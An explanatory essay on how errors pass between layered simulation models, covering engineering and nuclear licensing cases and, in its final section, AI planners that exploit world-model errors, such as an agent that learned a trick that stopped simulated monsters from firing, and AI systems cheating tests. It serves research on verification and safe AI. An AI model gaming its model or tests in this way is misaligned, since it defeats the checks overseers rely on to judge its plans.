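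Across more than two dozen experiments, the fusion yield was usually five to ten times lower than in two-dimensional simulations. Physicists adjusted the X-rays in their models until the simulated implosion had the observed timing and speed. This should have removed the error passed up from the laser calculation, but *Radiation hydrodynamics modeling of the highest compression inertial confinement fusion ignition experiment* (Clark, Marinak and colleagues, 2015) still reports significant discrepancies, especially in the yield.

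Edwards (2014), a set of slides from the laboratory that runs the facility, attributes the poor performance to uneven implosions, growing ripples and capsule material mixing into the fuel. Strong compression magnifies such flaws. Suppose the fuel's radius should shrink to a thirtieth of its starting value, but one side moves inwards 1% too slowly. That side ends up behind by about 1% of the original radius, or 29% of the final radius. A calibration that matches the average speed to within 1% can therefore leave a large error in the final shape.

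Later simulations added effects that the earlier ones had omitted or underestimated. One was the effect of the thin membrane that held the capsule in place, which disturbed the implosion more than anyone had expected. Measuring an intermediate quantity can stop errors from accumulating, but only errors that affect that quantity. The implosion's average speed contained almost no information about the disturbance the membrane caused.

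The physicists also changed the experiment to suit their models. A new "high foot" laser pulse made the implosion more stable and compressed the fuel less. The results came closer to the simulations, and the yield rose about tenfold, according to the abstract of a Caltech talk. Rosen (2014) reports that using cylinders with less gas and shorter pulses made the X-rays easier to understand. With lower compression, small errors grew less, whether or not the model included their causes.

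In December 2022 the facility achieved ignition, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. Spears and colleagues reported in 2025 that, before the shot, a statistical model combining simulations with data from earlier experiments had estimated the chance of ignition at above 70%. The forecast was successful, but it was for a design close to ones already tested, and it did not prove a limit on the error. Nobody could have corrected the simulations this way in 2009, when there were no such experiments to learn from.

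### Closures that fail when connected

In the design of San Onofre and Sleipner, results passed through the chain of programs once. When a closure runs inside a simulation, its output changes its input at the next step, so an error can feed back into the closure thousands of times.

Climate models are too coarse to include individual clouds, so a closure has to supply the heating and drying that clouds cause. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-Graining*, trained a neural network to do this, using data from a simulation with a 4 km grid, averaged over boxes 160 km wide. A network of this kind had been stable in tests on a single column of air, where the influence of the surrounding atmosphere was fixed in advance. When they connected their network to a global model, the simulation crashed within a few days.

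The network had learned to predict rainfall from conditions more than 10 km up because the two were correlated. This worked only while the correlation held. Removing the high-altitude inputs stopped the crashes, although the model's average state still drifted slowly.

A system with two variables shows how a closure can have no error in testing and still fail. Suppose the true equations are $a' = -a$ and $b' = -b$, and that $a$ and $b$ are equal throughout the training data. A network might learn

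$$a' = a - 2b, \qquad b' = -b.$$

This agrees exactly with the true equations whenever $a = b$, so no test on such data will reveal a fault. But the difference $a - b$ now grows exponentially at a rate of 1 instead of shrinking. If rounding makes $a$ and $b$ differ by 0.001, the difference reaches 22 after ten units of time.

The bound on error growth, $dE/dt \le LE + \delta$, explains what goes wrong. If we measure the model's error $\delta$ on states of the *true* system, $L$ must describe how fast trajectories of the *model* separate. If $L$ instead describes the true system, $\delta$ must cover the states that the model visits. In the example, $\delta = 0$ on the true states and true trajectories converge, but combining those two facts would give a reassuring but invalid bound.

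Rasp (2020) proposes a training method that deals with this directly. It runs the fine model alongside the coarse one and continually pushes the fine model towards the coarse model's states, so the network learns what should have happened in those states. Rasp demonstrated the method on a small test system. In earlier work, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) obtained a stable climate simulation lasting several years, but their network performed poorly at temperatures far outside its training data. Training on more varied states may also help with this kind of extrapolation.

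Stability has since improved. Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a climate model with a learned closure for five years, with realistic geography and clouds. They did this partly by imposing physical rules on when clouds can form. The average temperature at each latitude and height in the lower atmosphere stayed within 2 °C of the reference model. Errors remained in some regions, and a stable five-year run does not bound the error in the next run.

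Molecular simulations have a similar problem. Quantum mechanics gives the forces on a molecule's atoms, but the calculations are slow, so chemists train neural networks to predict the forces instead. They usually judge a network by its average force error on arrangements of atoms that were not in its training data. In *Forces are not Enough* (2022), Fu and colleagues instead tested networks by using them to simulate water, organic molecules, a peptide and solid materials. A low force error did not reliably lead to a good simulation, and some networks that predicted forces accurately produced unstable simulations.

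A simulation of one nanosecond takes about a million steps, and each step starts from positions that the network's own forces produced. If two atoms drift closer than any pair in the training data, one badly wrong force can throw them apart. The average error over recorded configurations gives almost no weight to such an event.

In 2025, Fu and colleagues proposed checking whether a network conserves energy during a simulation. Among networks that passed, those with lower force errors also tended to predict physical properties better. Like the hand calculation for Sleipner, this check uses a law that the correct answer must obey. It can reveal a bad model, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is good, because a network can conserve an energy that is itself wrong.

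### How the failures compare

| Failure | What one level passed to the next | Consequence or size of error | Assumption that was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Onofre | Speed of flow between tubes | 2.5 to 3 times too low | Both programs referred to the same gap, and tubes could not vibrate in-plane |
| Sleipner A | Shear force in a wall | 47% too low | The mesh was fine enough, and the strength formula suited the wall |
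| Ignition campaign | X-rays driving the capsule | Simulated yield 5 to 10 times too high | A model with the right implosion speed would give the right yield |
| Climate closure | Heating and drying by clouds | Crash within days | Accuracy in isolation would carry over to the connected model |
| Learned force fields | Forces on atoms | Some unstable simulations | A low average error would keep the motion realistic |

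A proved bound on the link error would have helped most at Sleipner. The physics in the finite-element model implied the correct shear force, so the error was purely mathematical, and a finer mesh or half a page of arithmetic would have exposed it. By contrast, neither program used for San Onofre included in-plane vibration, so only experiments on realistic tubes could have revealed it, and Mitsubishi had not tested a mock-up of this design.

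Extrapolation contributed to most of these failures. Mitsubishi applied a program written for square arrangements of tubes to triangular ones. The ignition campaign relied on models of an implosion more extreme than the experiments available to test them, and the learned closures were used on states absent from their training data. Each model had worked before, but under conditions that differed in a way that mattered.

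Many of the checks also shared a weakness with the model they were meant to test. Mitsubishi compared FIT-III with itself, Sleipner's engineers examined the places their software recommended, and the developers of learned closures tested them on data from the same source as the training data. Agreement in such a test does little to rule out an error that both sides share. The ignition campaign differed because experiments quickly contradicted the predictions, and a failed shot endangered nobody.

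These cases cannot show how often layered models fail, because few people study the models behind a system unless it fails. Sleipner's builder had already completed eleven platforms of the same general type. Mitsubishi used the wrong gap speed in its designs for five nuclear plants, but only San Onofre's generators developed the instability. Even a serious error between levels can stay hidden for years if the real system happens to have enough margin, so a record of safe operation does not prove that the models behind it were right.

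## How do engineers certify safety with layered models?

Nuclear plant operators rely on layered simulations to test emergency cooling because they cannot break the largest pipe of a working reactor. Since 1974, US law has set limits that the simulated results must meet. Engineers have no proven bound on the errors between the levels of these simulations, so they combine experiments, statistics and physical safeguards.

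### A legal limit on a calculated temperature

Most power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from uranium pellets, which sit in thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the water escapes, the chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 7% of the reactor's full power. Emergency pumps and tanks must refill the reactor vessel before the cladding gets too hot, because hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases more heat and makes the metal brittle.

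The current text of the US rule, 10 CFR 50.46, is in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The calculated peak temperature of the cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and oxidation may consume no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. Operators must analyse breaks of many sizes, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe with water escaping from both ends. According to *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026), regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for their actual goal of keeping the core in a shape that water can cool.

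One model calculates the power in each fuel rod, and another calculates how heat moves through the pellets and cladding. A system code then divides the vessel and pipes into cells and tracks the average amount, speed and temperature of the steam and water in each. The cells are far larger than a bubble or a droplet, so the code calculates friction and heat transfer using closures, which are formulas fitted to experiments.

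### From pessimistic models to best estimates

The original rule dealt with uncertainty by requiring pessimistic assumptions. Under its Appendix K, engineers must assume, for example, that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat is 20% above a 1971 standard. Such margins are easy to enforce, but they don't show how far the prediction is from what would actually happen.

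Several pessimistic assumptions may not give a pessimistic result. For example, if engineers assume that pressure falls faster, the core empties sooner, but the tanks that open automatically when pressure drops also add water sooner. A sound abstraction would come with a proof that it covers the worst case, and Appendix K has no such proof.

In 1988 the NRC began to accept realistic models as an alternative. Engineers who use one must compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results and show a "high level of probability" that the plant stays within the limits. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC's July 2026 package of proposed rules, explains that the NRC accepts 95% as high enough. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty.

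In 1989, the NRC and its contractors published a method for it called code scaling, applicability and uncertainty (CSAU). Experts first list the physical phenomena in each phase of the accident and rank them by their effect on the peak temperature. Heat stored in the pellets matters early on, for instance, and heat transfer to the rising water matters later. Engineers use the ranking to decide where to focus their effort, but they make no allowance for a phenomenon that nobody listed.

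Engineers then test the code against experiments of different sizes, from bundles of electrically heated rods to LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho whose operators deliberately caused losses of coolant. The comparisons give a range for each important input. If measured heat transfer falls between 0.8 and 1.3 times what a closure predicts, the engineers multiply the closure's prediction by a random factor from that range.

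Finally, they draw a value for every uncertain input, run the code and record the peak temperature. They repeat this many times and compare the results with the limit. CSAU's developers couldn't run the code enough times for the first demonstration, so they fitted a simple formula to the runs they had and sampled the formula. Later methods run the full code for every sample, so engineers have to decide how many runs are enough.

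### Fifty-nine runs

The usual answer comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Suppose that at least 5% of all cases exceed the limit. A random run then stays below it with probability at most 0.95, and 59 independent runs all stay below it with probability at most $0.95^{59} = 0.048$. If all 59 do stay below, engineers can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases lie below the limit, because

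$$1 - 0.95^{59} = 0.952.$$

With 58 runs the figure is 0.949, just too low. The number of uncertain inputs does not affect this figure, so the method works as well for 100 inputs as for two.

| Share of cases to show below the limit | Runs needed for 95% confidence, with none over the limit |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% (all but one in a million) | About 3 million |

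If each run takes an hour, three million runs would take one computer 342 years. Even then, the claim would cover only what happens after a pipe has broken.

The confidence also depends on engineers fixing the procedure in advance. A design with exactly 5% of its cases over the limit has a 4.8% chance of passing. If its engineers may draw up to ten fresh sets of 59 runs and submit the first that passes, the chance rises to 39%. The test can also reject good designs. A design with only 1% of its cases over the limit fails 45% of the time.

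Every run uses the same equations and varies only the inputs, within ranges that people chose, so the runs don't test the code itself. If the code omits an effect that adds 150 °F, and the hottest of 59 runs reaches 2,100 °F, the design passes even though the true peak would be 2,250 °F, which is over the limit. At San Onofre, every run would have used the speed in the wrong gap, no matter how many runs engineers did.

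The limit can also rest on incomplete physics. Cladding absorbs hydrogen as it corrodes during normal operation, and experiments after 1974 showed that hydrogen speeds up embrittlement. Cladding may therefore become brittle even if it meets the temperature and oxidation limits. *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (NRC, 2014) proposed new criteria, and McCree sent the Commission a draft final rule in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2016). But the regulation in force in July 2026 still had the old limits.

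### Testing from single effects to whole systems

Engineers look for model-form error, meaning wrong or missing equations, with a hierarchy of experiments. The lowest-level tests isolate a single effect, such as steam flowing past one heated rod. Intermediate tests combine several effects in part of a plant, and the highest-level tests cover a whole system. A code can pass every low-level test and still fail at a higher level because the effects influence one another. It can also match a whole-system test because two of its errors cancel, and the simpler tests may expose those errors.

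There is less test evidence for the higher layers. A laboratory can repeat a test on one rod hundreds of times, but LOFT had roughly a fiftieth of a large reactor's power and carried out only a few dozen experiments. Nobody has tested the rupture of the largest pipe in a full-size plant, which is the most important case under the law.

Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to include model-form error in the statistics in 2001. In its simplest form, they write a measurement $y$ under conditions $x$ as

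$$y(x) = \eta(x, \theta) + \delta(x) + \text{measurement error}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the code's prediction, $\theta$ is an unknown input such as a heat-transfer factor, and $\delta$ is the discrepancy, the gap between reality and the prediction that remains even with the best value of $\theta$. Engineers have to estimate both $\theta$ and $\delta$ from the same measurements.

Suppose a code predicts that cooling is proportional to the flow, $\eta = \theta x$, while the true cooling is $x - 0.1x^2$. Tests at flows of 1 and 2 give 0.9 and 1.6. One explanation is that $\theta = 1$ and the code overpredicts by 0.1 and 0.4. Another is that $\theta = 0.8$ and the code underpredicts by 0.1 in the first test and is exact in the second. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and repeating the tests could not distinguish them, because the data determine only the sum of the prediction $\eta$ and the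 discrepancy $\delta$. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem.

It does little harm at flows between 1 and 2, but suppose the real plant has a flow of 5. The usual statistical model of $\delta$ returns to zero far from the data, so the two explanations predict cooling of 5 and 4, while the true value is 2.5. Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied a similar example in 2014 and found that ignoring the discrepancy led to confident but wrong estimates of $\theta$. Including it helped only if the modeller already knew something realistic about its shape.

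### Why a correction may not carry to another scale

A small test facility cannot reproduce every feature of a large plant at once. A pipe a tenth as wide has ten times as much wall area for each litre of water, so heat stored in the metal matters more. A correction learned from tests in that pipe may partly account for this wall effect, which is weaker in the plant.

Sometimes the flow pattern changes with size. After a large pipe break, emergency water has to run down a ring-shaped space around the core while steam rushes up through it. In small models, the steam rose fairly evenly around the ring and held back much of the water. In the 1980s, engineers in Germany tested this in a full-size vessel, the Upper Plenum Test Facility. Steam escaped mainly on the side of the broken pipe and water fell on the other side, so more water got through than the small tests had suggested. The error happened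 to be on the safe side, but engineers couldn't have learned that from the small tests.

New reactor designs raise the same problem. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies may now support applications for commercial reactors with data from government demonstration reactors. They must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, but this helps only with differences that somebody recognises as important.

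### Safeguards outside the model

Reactor safety depends on several physical barriers as well as the temperature calculation, so that one failure does not cause a disaster. This principle is called defence in depth. Radioactive material has to escape from the cladding, then the vessel and pipes, and then the containment building. The containment can still hold even if the code got the cladding temperature wrong.

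Barriers also make small probabilities easier to justify. Suppose a large pipe breaks at most once in 100,000 reactor-years, and the cladding overheats after at most 5% of those breaks. Both then happen together at most once in two million reactor-years, and engineers need simulations only to establish the 5%.

But the gain from extra equipment depends on whether failures are independent. If each of two pumps fails one time in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, they fail together about one time in 900. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the backup power for several reactors. Afterwards, US operators re-evaluated the earthquake hazard at their plants, and the estimates for some sites changed noticeably.

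Monitoring checks the assumptions behind the calculation while the plant runs. For example, the estimated frequency of pipe breaks assumes that inspectors keep examining the welds, typically once every ten years. The NRC says it does not know how longer gaps between inspections would affect its estimates, and it proposes a minimum sample of inspections for the largest pipes.

Operators must also keep the plant within the conditions the analysis covers, such as a maximum power in any part of the core. If the analysis proves inadequate, the NRC can restrict operation until the operator resolves the problem. The NRC's examples of such problems include too little data to judge a model's uncertainty, use of a model outside the range of its data, and a phenomenon discovered after the agency approved the method.

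Operators must report code errors that affect the calculated temperature at least once a year, and within 30 days if the changes exceed 50 °F. They add up the sizes of the changes regardless of sign, so corrections of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F and require a report within 30 days, even though they cancel. This draws attention to codes that have needed repeated correction. One such report, NRC's *Callaway, Unit 1, 10 CFR 50.46 Annual Report* (2026), covers changes to two suppliers' models, the resulting temperature penalties and the remaining margin.

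Feedback from incidents works in a similar way, as long as operators report them. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists a September 2026 proposal to reduce routine reporting and revise the requirements for reporting non-emergency events. That could weaken the feedback, depending on which reports are eliminated.

### The changes proposed in 2026

In July 2025 the NRC denied a petition to drop the temperature and oxidation limits from 10 CFR 50.46. A year later, NRC (2026) announced a much broader revision of its reactor rules. The revision would keep the existing regulation but add an optional alternative, 10 CFR 50.46a, in which the 2,200 °F limit appears only in guidance. Companies could then justify a different limit for new kinds of fuel without asking for an exemption. The alternative would also require operators to address the ways cladding degrades, including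 the effect of hydrogen.

It would treat pipe breaks differently according to size. In pressurised-water reactors, the cutoff is the size of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop, which typically has an inside diameter of 10 to 11 inches, compared with about 30 inches for the loop itself. The 95% standard would still apply to breaks up to that size. For larger breaks, engineers could use a best estimate with no allowance for uncertainty and assume that grid power stays on.

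If an unbiased best estimate lies exactly at the limit, the true temperature has roughly an even chance of being higher. The chance of overheating after a break could therefore rise from 5% to about 50%. If a break occurs once in 100,000 reactor-years, the frequency of a break followed by overheating would rise from once in two million reactor-years to once in 200,000. The proposal partly guards against this with a separate cap: plant changes that need the new rule may together raise the estimated frequency of core damage by at most about one in a million per reactor-year. Because the cap applies to the total, a company can't avoid it by splitting a large increase into many small ones.

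The argument relies heavily on the frequency of large breaks, which nobody can measure directly. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years without a rupture of a main coolant pipe. By the reasoning behind Wilks's formula, that record shows only that such ruptures happen less often than about once in 6,700 reactor-years. The figure of one in 100,000 comes from a panel of experts, whose estimates the NRC published in 2008. The NRC has since checked the estimates against simulations of cracking pipes and against operating experience, and considers them cautious for the existing plants as a group. Operators of individual plants would have to show that the estimates apply to their plants.

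The proposal would also let a company change an analysis method without NRC review if it followed a testing programme that the agency had approved for that method. The NRC would mainly judge how the company tests its models, and less often the models themselves. Developers of new reactors could then update their codes as data arrive, but a method can pass a good testing programme and still produce a wrong number.

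The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), gave 23 November as the publication date for the final rule. By July, the agency's chairman expected the Commission to review the rule around the end of the year or in early 2027, according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). The NRC does not seem to have published the final rule by early December.

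### How certification compares with a proof

Wilks's formula is itself a theorem, and like any guarantee, it holds only relative to a stated model. Both certification and formal proof need a measurable stand-in for harm, a list of assumptions and a margin. A formal proof covers every case its model allows, but fifty-nine runs leave up to 5% of cases unaccounted for and set no limit on how hot the cladding gets in those cases.

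Nuclear engineers estimate the link error from experiments that are mostly smaller than the plant, and they have no proved bound on it. They accept this because other safeguards do not depend on the estimate and because they expect to correct it. For example, the discovery about hydrogen gave regulators a reason to revise a limit while other barriers remained in place.

This approach needs time, and engineers must be able to detect errors before they cause a disaster. Existing reactors have decades of operating data, and their designs change slowly. The NRC acknowledges that developers of advanced reactors often lack a large body of experiments when they first apply for a licence, so engineers have the least evidence about a model's errors at the stage when they rely on it most.

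## Do the bounds hold when an AI searches for plans inside the model?

Nuclear engineers run their models on designs that people have already drawn up. An AI system that plans inside a world model instead compares many possible plans and chooses the one with the best predicted result. That plan may look good because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, so the model's average error on past data doesn't limit its error on the chosen plan.

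### How a search finds the errors

Suppose an AI system buys used pumps for a power plant, using the coarse model in which every working pump fails with probability 0.01 a week. The best plan in this model is to buy the cheapest working pumps. But a seller who knows that a pump is cracked may ask less for it. If the cheapest pumps are nearly all cracked, almost 10% of them fail each week instead of the predicted 1%. The prediction was correct for a population in which one working pump in ten is cracked, but the AI system bought mostly cracked ones. This can happen even if the system doesn't know that cracks exist.

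A model can also mislead a planner even if it is right on average. Suppose every available plan has a true risk of 5%, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The plan with the lowest estimated risk is then the one with the most negative error, and is no safer than the others.

| Plans compared | Average estimate for the chosen plan | True risk |
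|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The model is the same in every row, and only the amount of searching differs.

A guarantee for a planner therefore needs a uniform bound, one that holds for every plan $\pi$ that the AI system is permitted to choose:

$$P^{\pi}_{\text{fine}}(\text{harm}) \le P^{\pi}_{\text{coarse}}(\text{harm}) + e \quad \text{for every permitted } \pi.$$

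The bound then holds however the AI system finds its plan and however long it searches. One way to get such a bound is to limit the error of a single step. If the two models' predictions for the next step differ by a total variation distance of at most $d$ for every state and action, then over $n$ steps the probabilities of harm differ by at most $1-(1-d)^n$, whatever the plan. For the pump, $d$ is 0.09, the gap between a cracked pump's failure rate and the model's. Over 50 weeks the bound is 99 percentage points, even though the average one-step error over the long-running population is zero.

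A sound abstraction satisfies the condition with $e = 0$, as long as it covers every action and every state. The interval model of the pump did so, but only by giving a limit of 99.5%.

### Exploitation of learned models

In model-based reinforcement learning, an AI system learns a model of its surroundings from data, then uses it to search for behaviour that earns high reward. If the behaviour succeeds only because of the model's errors, this is called model exploitation. *RENEW* (2026), which uses preference data to repair such errors, calls model exploitation the field's central vulnerability. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points to a mismatch of objectives, since training minimises the model's prediction error while the agent maximises its reward.

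For a 2018 paper, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs, then trained an agent to dodge the fireballs inside the imitation. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from firing. It survived for almost 2,100 time steps in the imitation, close to the maximum, but for only about 190 in the real game, roughly as long as an agent that moved at random. When they made the imitation more random, the trick stopped working, and a new agent trained in it survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

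In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) prove that some exploitation is almost unavoidable. They call two models exploitable if the models rank some pair of plans in opposite orders. If the permitted plans include every slight variation of at least one plan, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all the plans identically or one of them rates all the plans the same. Restricting the AI system to nearly optimal plans doesn't prevent this, and restricting it to a finite list of plans doesn't prevent it in general.

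This theorem is less of a problem for safety proofs than it may seem, because a proof doesn't need to rank plans correctly. Suppose a sound model gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk of plan A and 4% on the risk of plan B, while the true risks are 2% and 0.1%. The model wrongly ranks A as safer, but both bounds hold, so the risk is still below 3% if an AI system chooses A.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also prove a positive result, which relies on a uniform bound. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions for the next step, over all states and actions. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so a plan effectively looks a limited number of steps ahead. If that number is at most

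$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

there is no pair of plans for which each model favours a different one by more than $\varepsilon$ in total reward. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this safe horizon is about 11 steps. Making the model 100 times more accurate extends it only to about 101. The formula is tight, so a better proof could not lengthen the horizon without further assumptions.

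Exploitation isn't always severe in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that adjusts its actions to raise the predicted reward. On a simulated task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, predicted and actual rewards differed little. The paper suggests this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, which gives errors little time to grow. The test covered 30 episodes, ten from each of three training runs. Even if none of them had serious errors, as many as one in ten future episodes could still go badly wrong.

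### Keeping the planner where the model is reliable

A pessimistic planner considers a whole set of models and rates each plan by its worst result in any of them, as an interval model does with its imaginary adversary. If the set includes the true model, no plan can turn out worse than its rating. MOReL, a method from 2020, applies pessimism more crudely. When a simulated plan reaches a situation where the model is very uncertain, the simulation moves to a bad state and stays there, so the planner learns to avoid such situations.

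Another remedy is to use the model only where it is accurate. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, start from a bound of the form

$$\text{real reward} \ge \text{predicted reward} - C,$$

where $C$ grows with the length of the plan and with the model's largest one-step error anywhere in the region where the planner uses it. Nobody can measure that error directly without knowing the true dynamics. They therefore train several neural networks on different samples of the same data and treat disagreement among them as a sign of error. A simulated run ends when the disagreement at one step gets too large or when too much uncertainty has built up along the way.

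They report that a small one-wheeled robot learned to race with this approach from only 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller. They also describe a safety filter that learns which actions would eventually lead to failure and replaces them with the nearest safe ones. It cut failures about a hundredfold compared with methods that limit only the average number of failures. But the filter relies on sampled simulations, and Frauenknecht and colleagues state that it gives no rigorous guarantee.

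The weak point is inferring accuracy from agreement, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the failure records list each pump only as "working" or "failed", every network learns a failure rate of about 0.01, so the networks agree almost perfectly on the wrong rate for the cheap pumps.

The plant could avoid this error by restricting the plans. If the AI system must draw working pumps at random from the long-running population instead of choosing by price, the predicted 39% risk of failure over 50 weeks is correct again. But the plant would lose the savings that made the search worthwhile.

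### Simplifying a model for every agent at once

Rosas and colleagues ask how far a tester can simplify a simulated world without knowing anything about the agent inside it. They describe the world by its interface, which gives the probability of each sequence of outcomes for each sequence of actions. If two world models have the same interface, no agent, however capable, can tell them apart, so none can exploit the difference.

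The most direct simplification is bisimulation, which merges states that behave alike. It is essentially lumpability, except that merged states must also give the same probability of each outcome, and the match must hold for every action. Suppose a warehouse robot handles 20 boxes, each light or heavy and in one of ten colours. If colour has no effect on anything the robot does or senses, leaving it out reduces the possible combinations from about 10²⁶ to about a million, and every plan still has the same results.

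But anyone who wants to prove safety must also include the harm in the interface, as an outcome, before merging states. Rosas and colleagues define an outcome as something that affects the agent, such as an observation or a reward. If the red boxes contain a poison that harms only the customers who open them, the model without colours still predicts everything that affects the robot, but it is useless for protecting the customers.

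Bisimulation may not find the smallest model. A state can be redundant because its predictions are a weighted combination of several other states' predictions, even if it doesn't match any one of them. Rosas and colleagues show that we can always remove this redundancy from a finite model if we allow negative "probabilities". The smaller model still gives the right probabilities for outcomes, but nobody can simulate its states one after another or interpret them as situations in the world.

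A tester who wants to know what an agent could learn needs a different model, the ε-transducer. It merges two histories if they lead to the same predictions for every possible sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past. A tester would also like to run the model backwards to trace the causes of a bad outcome, but Rosas and colleagues prove that this works only for some models. So no single model is at once the smallest, the easiest to interpret and the best for tracing causes.

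All these reductions reproduce the interface exactly. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate reductions to future work and note that merging states that are only similar distorts the interface. A planner could find and exploit that distortion, so an approximate reduction would again need a uniform bound.

### Can anyone model the world accurately enough?

Rosas and colleagues' theorems assume a correct detailed model, but critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can build one for the settings that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world where harm happens. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the Perseverance rover's software before it landed on Mars in 2021, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that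 attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so proofs about software don't cover the other four fifths.

Many of the threats that worry safety researchers also involve human bodies and minds. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. A simulation of a person would also have to start from the right state. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls the biology that some proposals require "wildly past the state of the art".

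A reader replied that Dickson attacks a more ambitious plan than the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens, for instance, doesn't require simulating a human body. This is a fair correction, but the guarantee then depends on the list, and a planner could search for a harmful sequence that isn't on it. Another comment on the essay describes the same difficulty in software. A programmer may be able to prove that a program meets its specification, but it is much harder to prove that the program's ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server.

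Two commenters disagreed about the link errors. One held that each step from particle physics up to engineering loses accuracy "in a legible way", because physicists know what they are leaving out and why it doesn't matter in that situation. The other replied that such approximations suit particular applications, and that engineers often rely on measurements made at the higher level and overbuild their systems to suppress effects they can't model. The history of fluid mechanics supports both, since the equations describe air very well but nobody has proved a usable bound for a room of it. The second commenter's point is more serious when an AI system plans with the model, because an approximation that is harmless in the usual situation gives no protection if the system can choose an unusual one.

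Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, so they suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each.

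This answer works if the stated uncertainty covers the truth for every permitted plan. Their simple example assumes a model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each step. If the model is wrong in one situation out of 1,000, past data may suggest that $\epsilon$ is 0.001. But if the AI system steers into that one situation at every step, $\epsilon$ is 1. If a wide set of human behaviours includes an operator who sabotages the plant, every plan may fail the test, so somebody has to decide which behaviours to leave out.

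Their boldest argument concerns the most worrying scenarios, which involve an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such a system is possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

This argument makes it plausible that some accurate model can exist, but it doesn't show that people can obtain the kind a guarantee needs or prove a bound on its error. The AI system's knowledge may exist only as billions of numbers in a neural network that nobody can interpret. If people asked the system to write its knowledge down, they would still have to check the result. The system can also manage with less accuracy than a verifier because it can correct its course as it goes, much as a controller can balance a pole using a crude model. It also has to be right only about the plan it follows, while a verifier has to be right about every plan it permits.

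The verifier's one advantage is that the rules of a system can be much simpler than a strategy for exploiting them. Someone who plays chess badly can still write a complete model of the game in a page or two. This helps most where people made the rules, as in software, and least in biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise than hidden ones. But some safeguards, such as a reactor's containment building, depend on far fewer assumptions than others. People can also trust an explicit model too much, as they did with Mitsubishi's comfortable stability ratios at San Onofre.

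Omohundro's reply to Dickson narrows the disagreement. He wants engineers to design systems that people can verify, and he concentrates on infrastructure, such as software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secret keys. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. AI has since gone well beyond that, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows. Dickson's doubt that AI would help in time now looks weaker for finding proofs, but a better theorem prover doesn't provide the missing measurements of cells and brains.

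### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The British programme has moved towards problems where accurate models are easiest to get. David Dalrymple, its director at the time, explained the change in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for its verification tools, but it cancelled the competition for that funding because general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities.

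His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control are exposed to attack because connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. He also noted that it is harder for an AI system to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. Such a proof gives a uniform bound, but only for the behaviour the specification describes.

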